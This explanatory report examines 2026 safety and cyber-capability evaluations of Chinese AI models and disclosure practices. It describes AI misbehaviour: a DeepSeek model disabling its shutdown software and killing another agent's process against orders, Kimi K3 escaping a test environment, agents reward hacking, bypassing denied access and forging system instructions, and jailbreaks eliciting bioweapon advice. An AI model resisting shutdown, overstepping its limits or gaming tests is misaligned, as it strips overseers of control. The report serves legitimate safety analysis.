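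K3's result can therefore be compared only with the worst part of GLM-5.2's, the exploit tasks, which GLM-5.2 never refused. GLM-5.2 usually refused to help a user who said he was a thief. K3 might have refused too, or it might have helped him.

The finding also has no American counterpart. The American models in the assessment also made exploits because the institutes had switched off their system-level safeguards, and their exploits were better than K3's. Their trained refusals evidently didn't stop them either, at least under test conditions. Ordinary customers get those models with the system-level safeguards on, so the practical difference between K3 and its American rivals may come mostly from those safeguards and who controls them.

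K3 may have had a filter too. Its weights weren't public yet, so the institutes presumably tested it through a hosted service, although they mentioned only "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". If Moonshot ran that service with its usual filters, those didn't stop the attacks either. In that case, releasing the weights later removed less protection than it might seem, at least for this kind of work. Moonshot did lose the chance to add a better filter when it released them.

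### How preliminary the assessment was

The institutes described the results as preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks. K3's hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run. They estimated each model's overall hacking ability on a single scale, on which a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, raising an even chance to about 91%. For the other models, the institutes combined several kinds of test, but K3's estimate came from ExploitBench alone and so had a wider margin of error.

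The limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, may also have held K3 back. Each attempt at the network attack ended after 100 million tokens. Semafor complained that K3 uses far more tokens than American models, and UK AISI had found that raising such limits changes the capability it measures. An attacker with his own hardware can let the model run for as long as he can afford.

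A fuller test after 27 July could have dealt with most of these problems. The institutes updated their assessment on 12 August, but UK AISI's blog had listed no further evaluation of K3 by late October.

### One document, two stories

Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, cited the assessment, and David Sacks backed him. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), Sacks posted that the panic over Kimi had to stop because American models were still ahead, and that the gap was even bigger when unreleased models were included. He credited President Trump's light-touch regulation.

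A week earlier, Sacks had called K3's success "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the race to China, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He recommended light regulation both then, when K3 looked like a threat, and later, when it looked like a disappointment, so the assessment can't have had much to do with his recommendation.

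Several headlines matched his second verdict. In The Decoder's headline, K3 trailed "by a wide margin". Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, wrote that the result challenged "Washington's brewing anxiety" about Chinese open models. UK AISI's one-line summary was that K3 "trails leading US frontier closed weight models on cyber capability". None of these headlines or summaries mentions safeguards, although The Decoder's article covered them prominently.

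The trade site Forkast instead emphasized the release of Kimi K3's open weights. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, warned in the rest of the headline that "They Ship as Open Weights in Four Days". On the day of the release, the headline of Callahan (2026), *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*, continued "Its Open Weights Drop Today".

Forkast's reports went somewhat further than the evidence. The words "without pushback" appear in The Decoder's article but not in the assessment. Park wrote in a summary that K3 "has no safeguards against offensive use", but the institutes had found only that its safeguards didn't stop it from doing the work they gave it. The difference matters to anyone comparing K3 with GLM-5.2, which also had safeguards and built exploits, though it may not matter to someone whose network is under attack.

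Both stories are accurate about the main facts, but they compare K3 with different models. K3 does much worse than the best American models, which is the relevant comparison for judging which country is ahead. For a hospital protecting its computers, the relevant comparison is with the models criminals could already use. Criminals couldn't simply buy the American models in the form the institutes tested, but they could download GLM-5.2, and K3 was a moderate improvement on it. K3's weak score against the American models should therefore do little to reassure the hospital, though the improvement over GLM-5.2 was less dramatic than Forkast's headlines suggested.

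Semafor's column called K3 "kind of 'meh'" and judged that Chinese open models weren't yet capable enough to do much damage, but it also warned that people could strip such models of their guardrails and that later ones might be dangerous. The Decoder also quoted UK AISI's warning that the growing skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the safeguards finding in a letter of complaint to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked how Lutnick's department would keep future Chinese models from causing cyber incidents while CAISI had no permanent director. The last one, Chris Fall, had resigned in July. Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, and the K3 assessment contains none.

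Khanna also wrote that in August K3 had escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet during another group's evaluation. He asked Lutnick about both the finding and the escape as "security vulnerabilities", but they are different problems. The institutes had told K3 to carry out attacks, and its safeguards did not stop it. In the August incident K3 apparently went beyond its instructions, a failure of behaviour like that of the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face.

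### Mindgard's jailbreak of two Kimi models

In September 2026 Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, reported that it had jailbroken two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, into giving advice on biological weapons and assassinations. Mint noted that Mindgard had not established whether the advice would work.

Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and welcomed outside scrutiny, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). It also told Mindgard by email that it had found a "high refusal rate" in its own tests of similar requests. Both companies could be right. DeepSeek's R1 had been much safer with plain requests than with jailbreaks, so a high refusal rate on plain requests would be weak evidence of how Kimi handles disguised ones. Moonshot's reply would have been more informative if the company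 had given the rate and said whether its testers had tried jailbreaks.

Mindgard says it first emailed Moonshot on 27 July, the deadline for releasing the K3 weights, and heard back only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment in September.

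## Tests and disclosures from the Chinese side

Moonshot gave Mindgard no figure for its "high refusal rate", and most Chinese developers publish even less about the safety of their models. Nonprofits, laboratories and a government research institute in China do test these models. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, published an assessment of DeepSeek's latest model, reporting both progress and some alarming behaviour. In November several Chinese developers released models with reduced hacking ability, while the government considered banning the export of the most dangerous AI tools.

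### Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

Fangcun started in January 2026 and was incubated by two institutes at Tsinghua University, according to *【ＡＩ】機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險* on the Hong Kong financial site etnet (2026). Fangcun ran 34 evaluations, including five it designed itself, on several DeepSeek models. The newest was V4.1 Flash-1017, an update released on 17 October that was the most-used model on OpenRouter the following week.

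Fangcun ran its tests through DeepSeek's public service and received no funding, free computing power or special access from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. It finished testing on 25 October, so it had at most nine days with the update.

Fangcun tested the model's behaviour as an agent, such as whether it would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people. CAISI's jailbreak tests had measured safeguards instead, so Fangcun's results neither confirm nor contradict them.

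The update did better than earlier V4 models in several scenarios, including ones involving blackmail or access to dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate was 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere.

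The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task until told otherwise, and wasn't determined to stay on regardless of instructions. Fangcun's researchers took a similar view, writing that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". An operator who knows about the problem can therefore prevent most of it with one extra instruction, but an off switch should work even when nobody has given that instruction.

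Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the true rate could be higher than 39%. The rate could also be lower if the model took the shutdown warning as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve.

This problem isn't limited to Chinese models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% on a measure of test awareness, the highest of any model in the comparison. Anyone who discounts Fangcun's results for this reason should be just as wary of Claude's good behaviour in tests.

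### The same report in the Global Times

The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, interviewed Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, about the report. Its article began with the "substantial safety improvements" over earlier DeepSeek models and added that the new one approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. It acknowledged that the model had sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. But it left out all the percentages and any mention of shutdown, including the fact that the model had disabled its own off switch.

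Li told the newspaper that the tests didn't mean Fangcun had found "safety problems specific to DeepSeek", and that he wanted to draw attention to problems common to large models. He may well be right, since the model that hacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's. The position is also convenient for a young company that may want to work with other Chinese developers. Li, whose company is a third-party tester, said that the growing number of developers made such testers more necessary.

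He also argued that outsiders have more opportunity to scrutinize open-weight models than closed ones. That's true in general, but Fangcun tested this model through DeepSeek's public service, much as an outsider would have to test Claude.

Lutnick had presented CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek as an American victory, and the Global Times presented Fangcun's as Chinese progress. The results of both evaluations were more mixed and more useful than the publicity.

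### Safety results for 31 of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models to estimate how often Chinese developers publish safety results. Nine companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, had released the models between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models had results available by the time they came out, according to a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

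A result counted only if it concerned a named model and included something specific, such as how well the model resisted jailbreaks. A company's general statement that it had tested its models didn't count. For example, a public DeepSeek document describes safety evaluations and simulated attacks on the company's models, but readers can't connect that description to a score for any particular release.

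The count therefore measures disclosure, and a company that tested every model in private would score zero. DeepSeek may have run at least one private test. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of its models' most serious risks (Chang and Hsiao, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). DeepSeek published neither the results nor the scope.

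The 3.6% figure also depends on how SemiAnalysis counted releases. According to Arab48, the total included 116 research models, and the researchers didn't extend a result for a company's main model to its other sizes and versions. A developer that released a model in eight sizes and published thorough tests of the largest would get credit for one release out of eight, or 12.5%, though many readers would consider it fairly open. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety, because companies divide their models into versions differently.

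SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, so they would probably do better on their most powerful models. But this count doesn't show how much better, and American companies also release many small models and variants.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more damaging and doesn't depend on the denominator. One such report from any of the nine companies would have refuted it.

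The lack of test results at launch matters most for open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which nobody can recall if a later test finds a problem.

Published test results don't guarantee good safeguards. DeepSeek published unflattering jailbreak figures for R1 and wrote that its external filter reduced the risk. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, then tried jailbreaks on DeepSeek's own website, where the filter was presumably running. *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, the group's report, says they easily produced accurate instructions for making explosives and poisons. DeepSeek's disclosure was still valuable because it gave outsiders a specific claim to check.

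### Why Chinese developers publish so little

Chinese developers may publish little simply because no one requires them to. SemiAnalysis found that Beijing's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2026, warns of models that deceive evaluators or acquire permissions without authorisation, but imposes no duties based on a model's capabilities.

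Some developers may also think that the government would prefer silence. Chang and Hsiao attributed the secrecy partly to Beijing's cautious approach. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who writes the newsletter AI Under Heaven, cited Z.ai as an example. The company had published a list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and claimed that all of them were already public. Colville wrote that it later removed the list and announced that future findings would appear in state databases.

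DeepSeek is secretive about more than safety. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index from CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies AI models, scores the company's openness about many aspects of its work. DeepSeek earned four of the first 15 points, which concern how it gathered and processed its training data. Someone had asked the company on GitHub for the name of the program it uses to collect web pages, and got no reply. If DeepSeek won't disclose even that, its silence about a safety test is only weak evidence that the test went badly.

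The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded companies from several countries in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The table shows some of the grades.

| Developer | Country | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | B- | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C | C+ | B- |
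| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | C- | F | D |
| xAI | United States | F | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | D- |

The main divide in the grades is between three American companies and everyone else. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, but so did Mistral. xAI got the same grade for sharing information as Z.ai and Alibaba, and both Chinese companies did better than xAI and Meta on current harms. The full *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* calls Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, though Z.ai got only a D for sharing information.

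### What the technical papers admit

Chinese developers are sometimes more candid in technical papers, where they describe what went wrong while they trained their agents. Colville reviewed the 2026 papers and found many cases of *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. For example, a bookshop robot rewarded for every book it sells might buy the books itself.

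Moonshot disclosed that Kimi K3 had sometimes crashed its systems during training. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported that their agents had used the network to look for answers outside their tests. Colville judged DeepSeek the most forthcoming. The company admitted that its model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.

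None of the papers described an agent that broke out of a properly secured test environment or attacked another company, as OpenAI's model had done. This does not establish that Chinese models are better behaved, because Chinese law requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American law has no comprehensive disclosure requirement either, but the public first learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and Colville thinks a Chinese victim would be less likely to disclose an attack.

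Chinese companies also test one another's models. In a September paper that Colville described, Alibaba's AI group compared its Qwen3.8 with several American and Chinese rivals. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment to find answers, though Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, so the ranking needs confirmation, but the admission about Qwen3.8 is more credible because it goes against Alibaba's commercial interest.

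### Other Chinese testers

China has no close equivalent of CAISI or UK AISI. In February 2025 a group of prominent experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of the foreign safety institutes. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that its main job was to represent China abroad. As of June 2025, it didn't appear to have the structure to test models itself.

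The Chinese government tests models through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, and in July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks but that most of the published results are anonymous. Anonymity may persuade more companies to cooperate, but it also keeps customers from learning which models to avoid.

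Shanghai AI Lab published its own risk analysis that month, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The lab sorts risks into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow means that stronger precautions are needed. It couldn't rule out that most of the models it examined were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said it would need more detailed work to claim anything further. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that it couldn't rule out a similar danger from Claude Opus 4.

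The most systematic effort comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Its monitoring platform covers models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and tracks risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia explained that it publishes regular reports because one-off tests by outsiders don't show how risks change over time.

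CAISI's rankings have that weakness because it changed its tests between the DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 evaluations. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated (*AI Safety in China*, 2026). The finding on misuse agrees with the contrast between DeepSeek's 2025 models and GLM-5.2. If Concordia is right, the improvement is part of a wider trend and owes less to Z.ai in particular.

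The stagnation Concordia reported is compatible with Fangcun's finding that DeepSeek's latest model behaved better than its predecessors. Concordia's report came out in May, months before that model, and one developer can improve without the whole field improving.

"Safe" also doesn't always mean the same thing in Chinese tests. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University released a version of R1 called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. They had trained it to avoid toxic speech and incitement to crime, as well as politically sensitive content, according to *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025). It blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of threat but only a little over 40% of jailbreak attempts.

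If a model declines to discuss Tiananmen, a Chinese tester may therefore count it as safe while CAISI counts it as censored. A single model can even do well on one standard and badly on the other. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models that CAISI tested in 2025, but its answers also matched the Chinese government's narratives most often, at 25.7% when the questions were in Chinese, according to UDN's *美國政府發布報告 指DeepSeek存在多重缺陷與風險*. A safety score from China is hard to compare with an American one unless the tester reports results on political questions separately.

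### Models with less offensive skill

By November 2026, the Chinese developers Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive cyber capabilities and stronger defensive ones, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, so users could no longer download the full version and alter it.

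Alibaba can put filters on its flagship model and ban customers who misuse it, as Anthropic does with Claude. Moonshot instead removed dangerous material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and then released the weights. Removing the material has one advantage over training a model to refuse, because a user can strip out a refusal fairly easily but would have to train the model further to add the missing knowledge.

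DeepSeek, by contrast, advertised its model's capabilities. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical paper from September, claimed the best results of any open model on cybersecurity tasks. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. At a conference in November, a DeepSeek researcher acknowledged that open release could amplify safety problems and said the company was exploring limits on some capabilities.

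### How much Moonshot's filtering achieved

Moonshot reported that removing dangerous training data had lowered K3.1 Pro's cyber ability by an estimated 9.5 percentage points. Even so, the model scored 81 on Moonshot's internal cybersecurity benchmark, while K3 had scored 33, according to Colville.

If both figures refer to the same benchmark, K3.1 Pro would have scored about 90 without the filtering. It would then have gained about 57 points over K3 instead of 48, so the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Moonshot concluded that better general programming data had also made the model better at hacking. Finding flaws in software to fix them takes much the same skills as finding them to break in.

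The benchmark is Moonshot's own, but an outside tester got broadly similar results. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave K3.1 Pro the highest score of any open-weight model on its cybersecurity tests. K3.1 Pro had somewhat less dangerous knowledge than it might have had, but Artificial Analysis noted that, unlike Alibaba's Qwen, it didn't refuse any of the questions on safety grounds.

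On another important benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored only three percentage points below Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the British and American assessment that July, K3 had been far behind the leading American models at hacking. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 5 November anyway, arguing that defenders should have access to hacking skills too.

A September report by Z.ai and Concordia had suggested filtering as a way to make open models safer. Moonshot's experience suggests that filtering can slow the growth of dangerous skills but can't stop it while models keep getting better at programming. Li, of Fangcun, said the method balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect".

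### Restraint, compliance or commerce?

The government's plans are the most obvious explanation for the timing. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict foreign use of language models that officials considered "world-leading". Developers that want foreign customers therefore have a good reason to make their models appear less useful for attacks.

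The draft can't be the whole explanation, because it wasn't yet law and Moonshot probably chose its training data before October. But Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to top models since June, in meetings that involved Alibaba among others. The companies may have acted on the rules they expected.

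It's also not clear that Beijing's main aim is to prevent harm. Charles Li, an analyst at the security organisation TeamT5, told Bloomberg that the government increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets. An export ban would keep the best hacking tools away from foreigners but wouldn't stop Chinese companies from building them.

Companies could have made some of the changes for commercial reasons, without any rule requiring them. A company that keeps its weights private can charge everyone who uses the model, so Alibaba might have profited from its decision even if Qwen were harmless. This makes it hard to infer Alibaba's motive from its decision, or the motives of American companies from their decisions to keep models closed.

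Some Chinese experts appear genuinely concerned. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, warned in November that models' cyber skills, and soon their biological ones, would become capable of real harm. Zeng Yi, who directs a Beijing government institute on AI safety, went further, arguing in a party newspaper that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it was certain that people could control it.

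The developers' pace looks less cautious. Chinese companies released 16 models in one month that autumn, while Amodei was urging the industry to slow down, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the V4.1 models rejected the appeal because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

Moonshot's filtering was a limited form of restraint, because the company gave up some capability that competitors might keep. Alibaba kept control of its flagship, which is the stronger safeguard, but it may have done so for commercial reasons. Neither company stopped building more capable models, so the changes do little to rebut the competition argument that Chinese developers would carry on if the Americans slowed down.

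Comparing the versions these companies offer at home and abroad would reveal more about their motives. If a developer removed hacking skills from its models elsewhere but kept them in one it sold only in China, the export rules would be the likelier reason for the removal.

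## What the tests can and cannot compare

CAISI published six reports on Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026, counting the one it wrote with UK AISI. They covered different subjects, so a reader can't find a trend by putting the results in date order.

| Published | Model | What CAISI measured | Standing against American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | capability, cost, refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking, censorship, adoption | behind on almost every benchmark |
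| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | capability, censorship, adoption | behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and software engineering |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | capability, cost | about eight months behind overall |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | capability, refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking | level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 in hacking |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | hacking skill, and whether safeguards stopped the hacking tasks | far behind the best models in hacking |
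| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | hacking skill | about four months behind in hacking |

The four-month figure for GLM-5.3 comes from The Straits Times, which attributed it to NIST.

The DeepSeek V4 Pro report has no safeguards test, although Senator Budd's office cited the report in its letter about unsafe Chinese platforms. Only the GLM-5.2 report shows how readily V4 refuses, because CAISI used V4 there for comparison.

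### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Both models scored 40% on the hacking exercises in Cybench, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5%. K2 Thinking did much better in mathematics and slightly beat GPT-5 on one set of competition problems. After a month, it had less than 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had received in the same time after its release.

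K2 Thinking's censorship depended heavily on the language. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who asked only in Spanish would have found almost no censorship. Refusals of dangerous requests might also vary by language, so it helps to check which languages a tester used.

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It assumed that each model has a skill level θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when skill and difficulty are equal. It then found the skill levels that best fitted the test scores, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro's skill level was about the same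 as that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by roughly 13. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

The gap varied widely by subject. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 96% against 99% on one test. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, it scored an estimated 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

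DeepSeek's own figures, from benchmarks it had selected, suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI said it had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results. That list included two benchmarks whose tasks weren't public, and V4 Pro did poorly on both. CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar work.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and objected that CAISI's report showed a widening gap while an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. The two results could be compatible. If progress speeds up, American models improve more in eight months than they used to, so a constant eight-month lag produces a growing gap in scores.

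The eight-month estimate also covers only one model, V4 Pro, and one mix of subjects. By CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2's overall performance matched that of an American model about six months older, and its hacking performance matched that of one about four months older. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, rejected the assumption that Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. That doesn't contradict the eight-month estimate, which was for another model and included mathematics and science.

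V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

### Filters on for one side only

In the refusal, jailbreak and hijacking tests for its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI left the American models' filters on but ran the Chinese models without filters.

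There is a good case for testing refusals this way, because it reflects what a malicious person could get from each model. If CAISI had switched off the American models' filters, it would have tested a product that ordinary customers can't buy.

CAISI compared American models that had their developers' safeguards in place with Chinese models that had no added filters. People who run the Chinese models themselves can remove such filters, but many others use the models through a hosting company or the developer's own service, and some of those services have filters. CAISI warned that testing through the developers' services might give different results.

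The better comparison depends on the decision at hand. A police force worried about criminals who run their own copies should look at tests of the unfiltered weights. A business that plans to buy access from a hosting company should want a test of that company's service, which CAISI's figures may make look less safe than it is. CAISI's comparison cannot show which company trains its models more carefully, because the American results combine the effects of training and filtering.

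CAISI could separate the effects of training and filtering with two more tests. It could repeat the refusal tests on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters off, which would compare the models' training alone. It evidently had the necessary access, since it had measured their hacking skill that way. It could also send the same requests to Z.ai's service, which would compare one product with another. But that would let a Beijing company see a secret list of biology questions, which an American agency might have good reason to avoid.

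An American open-weight model would have been easier to test under the same conditions as the Chinese models. CAISI used one, gpt-oss, in its 2025 evaluation, but all the American models in the GLM-5.2 safeguards tests were closed, so CAISI could not test any of them under those conditions.

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 seem to have the same problem. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks never worked on "safeguarded Claude models". If those Claude models had Anthropic's filters on, as the phrase suggests, the result doesn't show how often Claude's trained refusals alone would have stopped the attacks.

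Smaller choices can also change a score. Z.ai supplied a prompt for mathematics problems, and without it CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower. On ExploitBench, the benchmark of browser exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI later the same month. The stated margin of error is under one point, so the testers probably ran the benchmark somewhat differently. Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint assessment, eight points above GLM-5.2, but the lead would be about 11 points if GLM-5.2's score were taken from CAISI's own report.

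### When a weaker model is more useful to a criminal

ExploitBench also shows why the filters matter. With filters off, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, so a criminal who could use either model without filters would prefer Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 is better at the work than GLM-5.2, but a user can only get it with its filters on. If it refuses to start, GLM-5.2 is more useful to that user.

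GLM-5.2 can come out ahead even if Opus 4.8 refuses only some requests. GLM-5.2's score is about 56% of Opus 4.8's, so the filters would have to cut Opus 4.8's score by more than 44%. For GPT-5.5, which scored 40.7% with its filters off, the cut would have to be more than 47%.

Readers can't tell from the published numbers how large the cut is. CAISI ran ten of the 41 tasks with the filters on, but reported only how many messages each model completed before it stopped, not how much of the exploit it had built by then. A model that stopped after 150 of its 300 messages might have done most of the work or hardly any. The early steps, such as making the browser crash, count toward the benchmark score but are of little use to a thief.

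After a refusal, a persistent criminal could reword the task, start again or divide it into innocent-looking pieces. If some of that works, he gets more out of Opus 4.8 than the first refusal suggests. Each attempt also gives Anthropic another chance to notice him and close his account.

Even the 21.4% is hard to convert into an estimate of harm. Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 in the joint assessment but never managed to run a program of its choice on the target, so GLM-5.2's points may all have come from partial exploits. An experienced hacker might be able to finish a partial exploit, but a beginner may find one no more useful than a refusal.

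CAISI would need to publish two ExploitBench scores for each American model to allow the calculation, one with filters on and one with filters off, and say how many fresh attempts its testers made after a refusal. Readers could then compare the filters-on score directly with GLM-5.2's.

The example was already out of date by the autumn. In its model description, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai claims that the new model more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. If that holds for ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would beat Opus 4.8 even with Opus 4.8's filters off. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 close to its Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.8. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic restricted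 access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill, while anyone can download GLM-5.3.

### What a compliance rate leaves out

A compliance rate is the share of dangerous requests that a model answers. It doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, and CAISI didn't check that in its biology test.

Accounting for accuracy could reverse a safety ranking based on compliance rates. Suppose one model answers 80% of a set of dangerous questions and gets half of those answers right, while another answers 50% and gets 90% of those right. The second model looks safer by compliance rate because it answers fewer questions, but an attacker who asked each model 100 questions would get 40 correct answers from the first and 45 from the second.

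Correct answers may still not help anyone carry out an attack. Some of Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 comes closer to measuring practical help because it recorded time and money. Kumari reports that researchers gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. The model combined them into an exploit after eight hours of work, which required 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The people guiding it knew what to ask for, so the experiment suggests how much time and money a specialist could save, but not what a beginner could achieve. Measuring the benefit to beginners would require giving them the same task with and without the model.

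Real crimes also provide evidence. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, wrote that the attacker had used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This case is better evidence of real misuse than any compliance rate, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed. To determine that, an investigator would need to know whether the attacker could have done the same with an American model, or with older tools and more time.

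Users can change an open-weight model's compliance rate by removing its safeguards. The committee put the cost of doing this to Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars in computing power. Anthropic removed the safeguards from GLM-5.3 and found, according to Kumari, that the altered model still performed most of its normal tasks. CAISI did not test any models with their refusals removed.

Test reports would be more useful if they included the cost of removing a model's refusals alongside its compliance rate. A few thousand dollars might discourage a teenager but probably not a ransomware gang. Once somebody has paid that cost and uploaded the altered model, everyone else can download it without paying it again.

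Averages for "American models" also hide differences between companies. In CAISI's safeguards tests for the GLM-5.2 report, all the American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Testers have also got past the refusals of some American models. The apparent size of the gap between the two countries therefore depends on which American companies a tester includes. CAISI's results are better evidence about Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic than about China and the United States.

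### Failure to refuse and loss of control

A model that fails to refuse gives its user what he asked for, whereas a model that people have lost control of does something they didn't ask for or had forbidden. A model can have both problems. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks and, in separate tests, ignored its instructions.

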